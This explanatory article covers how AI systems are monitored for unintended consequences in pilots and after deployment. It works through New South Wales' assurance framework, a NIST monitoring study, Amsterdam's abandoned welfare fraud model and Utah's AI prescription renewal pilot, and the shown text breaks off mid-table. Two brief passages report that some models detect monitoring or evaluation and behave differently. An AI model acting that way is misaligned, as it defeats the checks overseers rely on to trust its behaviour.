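# Monitoring AI systems for unintended consequences, in pilots and after deployment

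## What it means to monitor for unintended consequences

Monitoring an AI system means measuring what the system does in use and how that affects people. Much of this is routine, such as engineers checking that the service is running and its answers are still accurate. It is harder to monitor for unintended consequences, which are effects, good or bad, that the system's operator did not aim for. For example, a city that installs software to sort housing applications wants faster decisions. It may also end up with fewer applications from people who distrust the software and longer queues at the charities that help tenants appeal, neither of which will show up in the software's error rate.

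New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has had a written rule on monitoring AI systems for unintended consequences since March 2022. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, a list of 25 questions for state agencies that build or customise AI systems, requires agencies to monitor a system closely for harm, including by checking its outputs and test results. They should be able to quantify unintended consequences, harm to people outside the service and long-term impacts on the community, "even during testing and pilot phases". They must allow for the possibility that a test does real harm, "even if human testers are willing volunteers". If they plan to use the system in a new way or setting, they should think the change through and monitor it.

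The clause about volunteers applies where a system makes consequential decisions, meaning decisions that change what happens to a real person, such as an investigation, a prescription or a refusal. A volunteer is someone who understands the test and has agreed to take part in it. If a health service tries out an advice chatbot on fifty volunteers, and it tells one of them that her chest pain can wait until Monday, she is in danger even though she knew it was a test. Her consent also does not cover third parties, meaning people or organisations that the test affects without their agreement.

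According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the framework came weeks after the state's Ombudsman revealed that Revenue NSW, which collects state taxes and fines, had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019. No human oversaw the system, and it emptied the bank accounts of some vulnerable people.

### Kinds of system, kinds of harm

How much care an agency must take depends partly on whether its system is operational. An operational system has a real-world effect because it prompts a person to act or acts by itself, often using live data. A bus stop display that shows when the next bus is due is operational but low risk. A non-operational system produces analysis from historical data, such as a study of which bus routes ran late last year. The risk is usually lower, but a minister may still cut a route because of the study.

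The framework defines "operational" in two ways that don't quite match. Early in the document, the definition depends on real-world effect, but in the final assessment it depends on the use of real-time or near real-time data. Real-world effect is the better test when monitoring for harm. For example, a model that goes through last year's records every quarter and lists people to investigate affects those people, yet an agency could call it non-operational because none of its data is live, and the final assessment sets lighter conditions for non-operational systems.

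Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier condition. The NSW Government gives the example of a system that wrongly denies someone a pension, with no option to have the decision overturned. On this reading, irreversibility depends on the procedures around the system as well as on the injury, so the same wrong refusal would be reversible if the person could appeal. This is practical because an agency can build an appeals process, but it understates the harm a little, since someone who wins the pension back after a year has still gone that year without it. The framework's risk table partly covers such cases with a grade for harm that is reversible but has significant consequences.

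Secondary harm is harm to people who don't receive the service directly, or a knock-on effect such as lost trust. If a welfare office wrongly stops a mother's payments, her children also have less to live on, and her neighbours may decide not to apply. Cumulative harm comes from repeated use, though each use does little. The framework gives no example, but one would be software that picks the same family for a document check every few months. Each check takes the family an afternoon, but over five years a parent may lose a job because of them, and no entry in the office's records would look like a harm.

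### Pilot first

The NSW Government manages risk largely by having agencies start with pilots. If a risk of significant or irreversible harm remains after all planned safeguards and the project goes ahead, the agency must pilot it and then hold a formal review before expanding it. The same applies when a mid-range risk of reversible, secondary or cumulative harm remains. An agency that cannot answer some of the risk questions may still proceed if it treats those as mid-range risks, starts with a pilot and monitors it closely.

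The agency has to find out how dangerous a system is by using it on people, and the first of them are the most exposed to dangers the agency does not yet understand. Under the framework's safeguards, riskier projects need legal advice and consultation, some need an ethics committee's approval, and nobody should lose a right or entitlement without a way to appeal. Two provisions are oddly timed, though. Agencies should identify their mechanisms for monitoring and calibrating performance before they expand "beyond pilot phase", and an agency that has not made its goals public must explain them to the affected community before going beyond the pilot. Other passages require monitoring from the pilot's first day and consultation during design, but a careless agency could read these two provisions as permission to wait.

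### What different tests can find

The word "pilot" covers trials with very different levels of risk. In a shadow test, the organisation runs the system on real cases and records the outputs but does not act on them. For example, the housing software scores a thousand applications, but staff decide them as before, so no applicant gets a different answer. In a live pilot, the system runs on a limited scale and its outputs affect real people. A staged rollout expands a live system in steps, perhaps from one office to a district to the whole city, and each step goes ahead only if the results of the last one were good enough. This calls for a stopping rule, which is a condition, set in advance, under which the organisation pauses or ends the pilot or the system. The rule is worth little if the organisation writes it afterwards, because by then everyone involved has a reason to treat a bad month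 as an exception.

A shadow test can find wrong outputs before a live pilot begins, but it cannot show how staff behave once they see the score or whether applicants change what they write. Neither group is reacting to the system yet. Many unintended consequences are reactions of this sort, and they appear only when the outputs affect real decisions.

People monitoring an AI system have to distinguish its unintended consequences from the effects of other changes happening at the same time. If complaints rise by a tenth during a live pilot, the AI system may be the cause, or rents may have gone up. A comparison group of similar cases handled without the system helps to separate the two. If complaints rose just as much in that group, the system is probably not the cause.

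Monitoring needs to count both false negatives, the real cases a system misses, and false positives, the cases it flags wrongly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 housing applications contain a false statement. The screening software flags 40 of those 50 and misses 10, so its sensitivity, the share of real positives it catches, is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest applications, so its specificity, the share of real negatives it correctly leaves alone, is 855 out of 950, or 90%. Although both rates are fairly high, 95 of the 135 flagged applicants, about 70%, have done nothing wrong.

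The NSW Government's framework has agencies measure sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. The list omits the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged. Machine learning specialists call this share "precision", but the framework uses that word for how detailed an answer is. An agency could therefore complete every measure on the list without noticing that most of the people it investigates are innocent.

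False negatives are also easy to overlook in live use. Staff investigate the 135 flagged applications and learn which were honest, but nobody reviews the other 865. The 10 false negatives among them stay hidden unless the office checks a random sample of unflagged applications.

Good results also go out of date. They come from a particular deployment context, meaning the people, place, task, workflow and connected systems in which an organisation uses the AI. If the housing software is moved to a city with different tenants, the 80% may no longer hold. It may also stop holding in the original city because of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that makes earlier test results a poor guide. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026), part of an American assessment framework for AI, is stricter on this than the New South Wales rule. It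 requires a full new assessment when a system is applied to new uses or new populations, or when there is evidence of unexpected behaviour.

### What the 2026 redesign kept

The New South Wales framework has changed twice since 2022. A 2024 revision renamed it the AI Assessment Framework (NSW Government, *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*). In January 2026 the state's Office for AI replaced it with a much shorter tool. Daniel Ward of that office told Digital NSW, the government's digital service, that the old assessment took upwards of 40 hours. Agencies now answer 16 questions in a spreadsheet, and built-in scoring sets the risk level, which agencies used to judge themselves. Riskier systems go on to a longer "deep dive".

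In 2022 an agency could skip the assessment for a widely available commercial product that it used as intended and did not customise. The requirement now covers all government use of AI, whether or not it belongs to a formal project, according to Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), the official page on the current tool, which has since been updated for the new workbook. The new version also strengthens the earlier focus on context by requiring agencies to repeat the assessment whenever "features, datasets, purposes or decision contexts change".

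Irreversible harm now also carries more weight. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the redesign, separates intrinsic risks, which exist whether a machine or a person does the task, from design risks, which better design can reduce. Irreversible harm is an intrinsic risk and makes a system high-risk by default, while the means of redress are a matter of design. The pension example mixed the two, but adding an appeals process no longer changes how the tool classifies the underlying harm.

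The rest of the 2022 wording is harder to trace. The redesign has ten dimensions of risk, and none is named for secondary or cumulative harm, although one covers the affected population and its vulnerability. The official page mentions neither pilots nor volunteers. Ward told Digital NSW that all the knowledge in the original "is still retained" and surfaces "at the appropriate time", so the monitoring rule may well survive in the deep dive or in the instructions that an answer triggers, but the published descriptions don't show whether it does. One reason to expect it outside the main questions is that, as CSIRO explains, the designers avoided asking whether an agency has used a particular safeguard, which is what the old question about having a way to monitor performance did.

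UNSW's *AI Assurance Framework*, which the Sydney university wrote for its staff, repeats the original passage on monitoring almost word for word. It keeps the duty to quantify effects during pilots but leaves out the reference to volunteers.

CSIRO reports that the designers tried the new logic on more than 2,400 AI uses, including 20 reference cases with a known level of risk, and that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. This is good evidence that the tool sorts systems sensibly when an agency fills it in. It doesn't show whether agencies will notice harm later, and their record on that is mixed. The state's Audit Office found that Revenue NSW, the office behind the emptied bank accounts, had not reassessed some of its AI tools for risk since 2023 (iTnews, 2025). iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that systems already in use will not need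 a new assessment under the redesign unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly. Those systems could still get worse through drift, which can happen without any change to their features.

### Six things to monitor

The American literature approaches the subject from an engineering perspective. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to map what organisations monitor and where they struggle. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards body, which published it as NIST AI 800-4. They define the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in "at least partial working operation". A live pilot therefore counts as deployment, and an organisation cannot put off monitoring by calling its system a trial.

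The study began with 23 papers, followed by three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and a larger one with 157 attendees. Citations and attendees' suggestions brought the total to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six themes, and excerpts from the papers went into the same six. The results describe what practitioners find difficult, but don't measure how well any monitoring method works.

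| Category | What the organisation measures | A difficulty that practitioners raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of what they get | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
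| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Rules keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Such neglect would matter for monitoring because many unintended consequences begin with people adjusting to a system.

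The main reason to monitor AI systems in use is that testing before release has limits. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, can give different outputs for the same input, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee a good one later. Developers also connect models to other tools and build them into larger workflows, which the usual benchmarks do not measure. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use. Not all of these reasons apply to simpler systems. A fixed scoring formula always gives the same output for the same input and cannot detect a test, but it may still be applied to people and circumstances that its testers never saw.

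### What stays unwatched

To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues limit measurement to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes societal indicators and broader economic trends. Their sixth category does not fully make up for this omission, because it covers properties of the system that have wide effects, and the effects themselves may appear where the operator keeps no records.

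Much secondary and cumulative harm does not appear in a system's logs. Someone who decides not to apply for housing, for example, leaves no record in the housing software. Incident reports might catch some of what the logs miss, but Rao and colleagues record doubts about those as well. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case, people often don't know that they can report a problem, and workshop attendees complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what makes the news. The 2022 New South Wales rule requires the agency that runs a system to monitor its long-term impacts on the community, but offers no method for measuring them. An agency would struggle to do this alone, because it would need surveys of people it does not serve and figures from before the system was introduced.

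Attendees at the American workshops could not agree on who should do the monitoring. An operator has the data but also an interest in reporting good results, while outsiders tend to get involved late. Revenue NSW ran its debt recovery system for about three years, and an outside body, the Ombudsman, revealed the unlawful use.

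## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a harmless test followed by a live pilot

Amsterdam's welfare department began looking for harm before its system affected anyone. In 2019 the city started designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which social assistance applications to investigate. Staff tested it on real applications without acting on the results, found bias against migrants, corrected most of it and began a live pilot in 2023. The pilot showed bias in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

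Outsiders can follow the case closely because the city shared its files. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the documents in January 2023 and examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European law barred the city from handing over applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. This arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures, though the differences did not change the substance.

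The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had earlier used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes several scandals, including this one.

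### From a score to an investigation

In the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them ending in rejection, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

The model used 15 features of an application, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature (and sometimes for pairs of features), adds up the contributions and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Staff can see how much each feature added to an applicant's score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went on for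 further investigation.

A flag led to a human review and did not itself stop anyone's benefit. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the system, one enforcement employee first checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third person in another department made the final decision. But the choice of whom to investigate still mattered, because the investigation was itself a burden. Officials could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, and much-needed payments could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, told the journalists that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

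The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in the old process flagged only about 7% of people. The training data came from people someone had already suspected, but the model had to score every applicant.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that the training share is exactly half, that the score is a probability, and that the true share among ordinary applicants is 7%. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Multiplying these by the ordinary odds of 7 to 93 gives a real chance of only about 9%. For a flag to mean a 56% chance among ordinary applicants, the threshold would have to be about 0.94.

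The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on foreigners, the labels would have passed that bias on to the model.

### What counts as a fair share of mistakes

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. If the shares are equal, the same proportion of each group faces needless investigation. Another measure, the false discovery rate, divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of people flagged in the group, which gives the chance that a flag is wrong.

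Lighthouse Reports published both for the city's first model, along with two other measures. The table converts the percentages into people per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, out of the whole group | 346 of 1,000 (35%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 137 of 1,000 (14%) | 177 of 1,000 (18%) |
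| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 137 of 346 (40%) | 177 of 530 (33%) |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 137 of 530 (26%) | 177 of 403 (44%) |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, since they received about 30% more wrong flags per person. The same model, applied to the same people, was unfair to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken.

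The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency and captured too little of the effect on vulnerable groups. The measure also depends heavily on the labels, which is another reason to distrust it here. Investigators had upheld about 353 of the 530 flags against non-Dutch applicants. If they were wrong about one in ten of those, 212 of the 530 flags (40%) would be mistaken, and the apparent unfairness to Dutch applicants would disappear.

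The measure the city chose also has a weakness. It does not show the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone whose application is in order will be investigated anyway. That rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants, a much bigger gap than the 30% the city was trying to close.

No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the two groups. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so these two error measures can both match across groups only if the model flags the same proportion of each. In this data, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants had the "investigation worthy" label. If the share flagged and the false discovery rate were the same for both groups, the same proportion of each group would be wrongly flagged. But a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants lacked the label, so their false positive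 rate would be higher. Those percentages are also far above those in ordinary practice, so the table shows how the measures behave but is a poor guide to how many people Smart Check would flag on a normal day.

### The shadow test and the repair

In a shadow test, the city ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's fairness measure, the false positive share, suited this test well because staff only had to recheck the flagged applications and count the people in each group to calculate it.

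The results in May 2022 showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city had measured its caseworkers' mistakes in the same way, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

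The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias. It turned to reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others without changing the cases themselves. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a case's weight is the expected share of cases with the same group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by their actual share in the data.

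Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 training cases concern non-Western nationals and that 500 of the 1,000 deserved investigation. If nationality made no difference, 150 of the non-Western cases would have deserved investigation. If 180 did, each of them gets a weight of 150/180, or 0.83, while the other 120 non-Western cases each get 150/120, or 1.25. The Western cases are adjusted in the opposite direction, to 1.09 for those that deserved investigation and 0.92 for the rest. After weighting, half of each group counts as deserving investigation, so features correlated with nationality lose much of their power to predict which cases deserve it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

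The repair worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity widened after the change.

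Ionescu and colleagues show how such harm can stay hidden. They ran reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets in which a medical event affected 7–14% of people. When the group with more cases was a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this increase, and overall accuracy barely changed. In medicine, a patient whose case is missed gets no help. In Amsterdam, a missed case meant that the applicant wasn't investigated, so the harm would instead fall on Western applicants, who would be flagged more often. The simulations also assume correct labels. If Amsterdam's investigators had been unfair to migrants, some of the shift would have corrected for that unfairness.

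Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model balanced between nationalities could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. He wrote that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city was still confident in the model. In internal tests, the reweighted version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city stated in its public register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A second shadow test, on applications that arrived after the reweighting, would have checked these claims at no risk to anyone. Lighthouse Reports describes no such test between the reweighting and the pilot.

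### The live pilot

In the live pilot, the city ran all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, through the model, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but the city says it began in April.

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first shadow test. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation than under the old process. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had missed this because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

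The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, as one would expect when more than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation. Raising the threshold would have been simple. The problem should also have been noticeable during the shadow test, which used recent applications, because a count of flags per hundred would have been enough to raise suspicion.

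The reversed bias is harder to explain, and no published analysis settles its cause. Reweighting can push wrong flags onto Dutch applicants, but it doesn't explain why the two groups looked equal in testing and unequal a few months later. It explains even less about the bias between men and women, because the city did not reweight by gender. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, which would be drift. The staff who judged whether a flag was right may also have judged differently once their answers had consequences.

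Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination "once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's experience is a little more encouraging. The shadow test exposed the first model's bias before it had harmed any applicant, although the repaired model's faults emerged only in the live pilot with real applicants.

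### Could the reversal be chance?

Sixteen hundred applications is a small sample for comparing how often the model wrongly flagged men and women. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. That would be 80 men, and a rate 22% higher would be about 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in six. That probability depends on how common wrong flags were. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of men, it would be one in three, and at 20% it would be about one in thirty.

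The city compared groups by age and nationality as well as gender. Each added comparison made it more likely that at least one would show a worrying difference by chance.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole swing, from 14% more wrong flags for men in the shadow test to 22% more for women in the pilot. If 10% of men were wrongly flagged and the shadow test's figure were exact, a swing this large would happen by chance about one time in fifty. The shadow test had its own sampling error, so the real probability is higher. On these assumptions, the pilot is weak evidence that the model was biased against women, and somewhat better evidence that the shadow test was a poor guide to what the model would do in use.

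### Nobody left to compare with

During development, the city measured its caseworkers' performance and could compare the model with them. It could not do this in the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, leaving no comparison group.

The version republished by the Pulitzer Center seems to contradict this, since it describes a human reviewing the same application at the same time. The two accounts might be compatible, because the register entry says the city planned to have the model label each application and an enforcement employee then check the label. Such a check can catch a wrong flag, but it doesn't show whom a caseworker would have flagged without seeing the model's answer, which is needed for a comparison.

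The loss matters because the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals in the pilot, as caseworkers had tended to do before. If caseworkers in the summer of 2023 would have wrongly flagged women 30% more often than men, Smart Check was an improvement, but if they would have done so only 10% more often, it made things worse. The city could have found out which was true by leaving a random share of applications to the old screening. Instead, it could only look back at figures from earlier applicants.

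### Two accounts of how it ended

The city reports on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that in the final evaluation, at the end of 2023, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. It describes the pilot as positive on the chosen measures. By the city's account, the project ended because the decision lay with the city council, which shared the concerns of the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives that advised on welfare.

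The journalists give a different account. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective" and says officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the model passed its test phase after some adjustment, then disproportionately labeled certain groups as fraud risks.

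The city and Lighthouse Reports may partly be using different measures. Suppose the old process flagged 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the new one flagged 140, 74 of them wrongly. The proportion of wrong flags would have fallen from 55% to 53%, but 19 more people would have been investigated needlessly. The city had aimed to reduce the proportion, but in its summary it claims that the number of wrong flags fell. That is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the model flagged too many people and too many of them wrongly. On effectiveness, the journalists' account is more convincing because it relies on tables of outcomes that the city supplied. On bias, "inconclusive" fairly describes what 1,600 applications can establish.

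Who deserves credit for ending the project is also less clear than the city suggests. The Participation Council advised stopping in March 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing some variables, including age, but launched the pilot a year later anyway. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. De Zwart formally recommended ending the project in early November 2023, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it later that month. The city council endorsed the decision the following April.

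Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the project could not meet with certainty the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination. This was a strict stopping rule, because a three-month pilot could hardly have proved that no group was worse off. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and wanted about 12 more months of testing. That would have produced better evidence, but it would have meant testing the model on more applicants who had not volunteered. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

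The city monitored the pilot for effectiveness, false positives, bias and transparency, which would not reveal other possible effects, such as people becoming less willing to apply. That worry is reasonable, given a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. It found that recipients fundamentally rejected AI in welfare decisions and that a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

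After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city listed its safeguards for human decisions, which include having a second person check every decision on an application. It also reported 301 complaints in three years about how welfare staff had treated people. Staff did not sort these complaints any further, and since 2020 they had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the description.

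## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a pilot in stages

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew some of their prescriptions. A physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and the plan is to withdraw that check in stages as evidence of safety builds up. The chief worry is injury, which may be rare or slow to appear. Ruling it out takes far more cases than testing for bias, and Amsterdam's pilot was too small to settle even whether its model was biased.

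The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with physicians. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules temporarily so that a company can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

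### How a renewal works

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because of their risk of abuse, such as opioids), injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

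Patients join voluntarily by creating an account, proving their identity and sending a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system then checks for more recent records in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The AI asks whether the drug is working, what else the patient takes, whether there are side effects or new allergies, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug calls for. The charge is $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

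Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and get their consent. Unlike Amsterdam's welfare applicants, these patients are therefore volunteers, although someone who has run out of tablets and can't get an appointment is not entirely free to decline.

The AI must hand a case to a physician if the request falls outside clinical guidelines, the patient's answers conflict, the condition looks complicated, or the records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

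### Three phases

| Phase | Patients | When physicians review | What a wrong renewal can do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Nothing, if the physician notices |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every decision | Reach the patient |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Reach the patient, probably without any review |

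Published accounts differ on whether the number 250 refers to prescriptions or patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar account. The correct count is patients, because the agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system". *JAMA Health Forum*'s *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also counts patients.

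The drug list has at least nine classes, so the per-class reading would require at least 2,250 renewals before the first check ended for every class. Under the agreement, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients renew several drugs, which raises the average a little, but common drugs will account for most requests, and some rare ones may go untested.

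The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. The state has since written that the system must show consistent safety before phase two, but it did not attach a number to that requirement either. The state can cancel the pilot at any time and for any reason, but the agreement contains no rule for when it should.

Progress has been slower than the plan might suggest. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. By the end of September patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic reported in November. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available then, which suggests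 that the state had extended the original 12-month term. It included the two later phases in its description of the design but didn't report that either had begun.

### Two figures for the same agreement

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages and calls the sample small, but doesn't give the number of cases. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

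| Outcome | Reported share | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of the 720 | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 6% of the 720 | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted it | 3% of the 720 | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a physician | 28% | 280 |
| Physician thought this was right | 69% of the 280 | 193 |
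| Physician thought this was too cautious | 31% of the 280 | 87 |

The AI completed about a quarter of all requests through September, so the 72% must describe only requests that reached a decision. The rest may have failed at an earlier step, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, but the published figures don't include the reasons.

Physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of recommended renewals if only the first opinion counts, and in 97% if approval by either physician is enough. The second figure is biased in the AI's favor because second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had reviewed all 720 renewals and questioned 9% of them, as the first physicians did, they would also have questioned 43 of the 655 that the first physicians accepted. Both physicians would then have approved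 612 renewals, or 85%.

On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, which reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. The result is respectable, but these physicians saw the AI's recommendation before judging it. They might have agreed with it less often if they had made their own decision first.

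Doctronic's physicians did the reviewing, so the company was in effect evaluating itself. The state has since started an independent review by 10 volunteer clinicians, who can show whether Doctronic's physicians were too lenient. However, they can't learn facts that the AI failed to collect unless they also contact patients or obtain their medical records.

According to Nonalgorithmic, reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. It is unclear whether the physicians worked for the company or were the state's volunteers. At the earlier rate of 3%, about 430 renewals would produce 13 such cases, so the number is not surprising. The company describes its results as "no adverse events", but that is compatible with a fair number of doubtful decisions that a physician caught in time.

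Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had escalated too cautiously. This would spare some patients a wait, but it could lead the system to approve some requests it had been right to escalate. The earlier results would come from a version no longer in use. Under the agreement, the patient count in each phase continues even if the company changes the system partway through.

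### How much 250 clean cases can prove

If 250 patients renew their prescriptions and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each patient independently has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, at least one patient would be harmed more than 95% of the time.

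Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 clean cases, the limit is 3/250, which is 1.2%, or one patient in 83. With 1,250 clean cases, the total after phase two, the limit falls to 0.24%, or about one in 417.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a harm entirely.

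| True rate of harm | Chance of no case in 250 patients | Chance of no case in 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

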